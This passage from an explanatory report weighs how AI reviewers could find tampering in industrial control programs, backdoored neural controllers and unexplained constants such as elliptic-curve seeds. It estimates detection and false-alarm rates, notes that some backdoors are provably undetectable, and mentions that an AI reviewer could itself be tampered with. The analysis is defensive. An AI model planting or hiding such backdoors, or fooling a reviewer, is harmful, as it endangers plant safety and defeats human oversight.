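Defenders also have better AI. In May 2026, AISI noted that defenders had reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think that AI lowers the barriers for attackers but also gives defenders new abilities. DIGIT describes a tool that examines suspicious files away from a plant's real systems and writes a report on how they work and what they target.

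None of these accounts gives the two figures a plant would need: the share of planted changes the AI misses and the share of clean programs it flags. Recognising that someone has deliberately removed a shutdown condition also differs from finding an accidental vulnerability in ordinary software, because an AI reviewer would have to know that the condition should be there.

The nearest published figures for ladder logic come from the formal checkers described earlier, which caught nearly all the malicious programs in their easier tests and about half in the hardest. These checkers search for violations of a written requirement, so their scores don't show how well a language model would do when reading a program without such a requirement. For neural controllers, the nearest figures are the TrojAI detector scores, which came from specialised classifiers and search methods.

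False alarms could matter as much as missed tampering. An AI reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless rungs would raise about 20 false alarms on a program with 2,000 rungs, and a utility with 40 such programs would have about 800 to check. If the reviewer looked only at rungs changed since the last known-good copy, and each program had 12 of them, it would raise a false alarm on about one program in nine. Good version records would therefore reduce this utility's false alarms more than a moderately better model would.

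AI reviewers could make a large difference to premises 2 and 3. In the earlier invented example, half of all tampering was in the logic, and human readers found 24% of the total. An AI reviewer that read 95% of the altered programs and recognised the harm in 90% of them would find

0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

or 43% of all tampering. Even a perfect reviewer could not get above 50%, because the other half is in settings, sensor readings and other places outside the program.

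Small utilities may not benefit soon. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that a coalition of private companies help municipal water and electric utilities secure their older control systems, with support that includes money, expertise and freely available tools. The US Department of Energy has released a testing tool called Stormbreaker that makes a task progressively harder until a model fails. A utility could use a similar tool to find out where an AI reviewer becomes unreliable, instead of relying on a vendor's claims.

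Someone could also tamper with the AI reviewer, as Walita and colleagues did with attack detectors. A plant that relied on AI to read its ladder logic would shift some of its trust from the controller to the reviewer.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

PID gains and network weights are numbers that don't show why someone chose them. The same problem arose in cryptography. Widely used US standards for digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, a type of equation, and the NSA supplied the "seed" numbers behind particular curves without explaining where it got them. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen the seeds to create a backdoor. The seeds were public for more than two decades, but people couldn't tell from reading them whether that suspicion was correct.

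Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude revealed where the curves came from, which explained a decades-old mystery.

An explanation of where such numbers came from is most convincing if other people can rerun the process. Suppose somebody suggests that one of the 160-bit seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Anyone could run the generator from each possible time and look for the seed. If the clock could have shown any second in a ten-year period, there would be about 315 million starting points, and the chance that any of them would produce a given seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁹.

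In this example, even a match would not strictly rule out a backdoor, because whoever made the seed could have tried many clock times and kept one that gave a weak curve. But there are so few possible clock times that this would work only if weak curves were fairly common.

Plants could check their own unexplained numbers in a similar way. If engineers keep the training data, the software and the random numbers used in training, they can retrain the tank's 81-number network and see whether they get the same weights. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights after training, but not that the data was clean, since retraining on tampered records would reproduce the backdoor. The same check and the same limitation apply to PID gains that software has tuned from recorded data.

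This check requires only that the plant have records of how its numbers were produced, so it can work even if nobody can read the controller. A mandate for readable controllers would not necessarily require those records.

### Which controllers gain most from better AI

AI could reduce the advantage that short, readable programs have over long ones. An engineer would need about four working weeks to read the 10,000-leaf dosing tree, but an AI system could go through every leaf without getting tired. If it could also explain compiled code reliably, storing a readable version on the PLC would matter less. Regulators might then shift their focus from whether an engineer can follow the whole program to whether an engineer can check the AI's findings.

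People can check a reported fault in either kind of controller. If an AI reviewer flags a rung as overriding the high-level cutoff, an engineer can read the rung. If it flags an input as making a neural network run the pump at full speed, the engineer can try that input in a simulator.

A verdict that a controller is clean is harder to check, and ladder logic has a clear advantage here. An AI system could write the requirements and run a formal checker to produce a proof that does not depend on trusting the AI, although engineers would still have to make sure the requirements were the right ones. An almost exhaustive test might be nearly as convincing for a neural network with only a few inputs, but with hundreds of inputs, engineers would often have to trust the AI reviewer.

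AI could still make neural controllers much easier to inspect. Much of the work in detecting backdoors is training example networks, adapting detectors and searching for triggers, and AI agents could do more of it at lower cost. The theoretical limits would remain, however, because the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable apply to any efficient test, including those an AI system runs or invents.

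Better AI probably gives legible controllers an advantage when nobody has a trusted earlier copy. It probably gives neither kind an advantage when a plant only needs to confirm that a file has changed. It may also make tampering in small neural controllers almost as easy to detect as in legible ones. A direct test would be more informative than any of these arguments. Researchers could put the same harmful behaviour into a ladder program and a neural controller for one plant, give both to engineers working with and without AI, and count the misses and false alarms.
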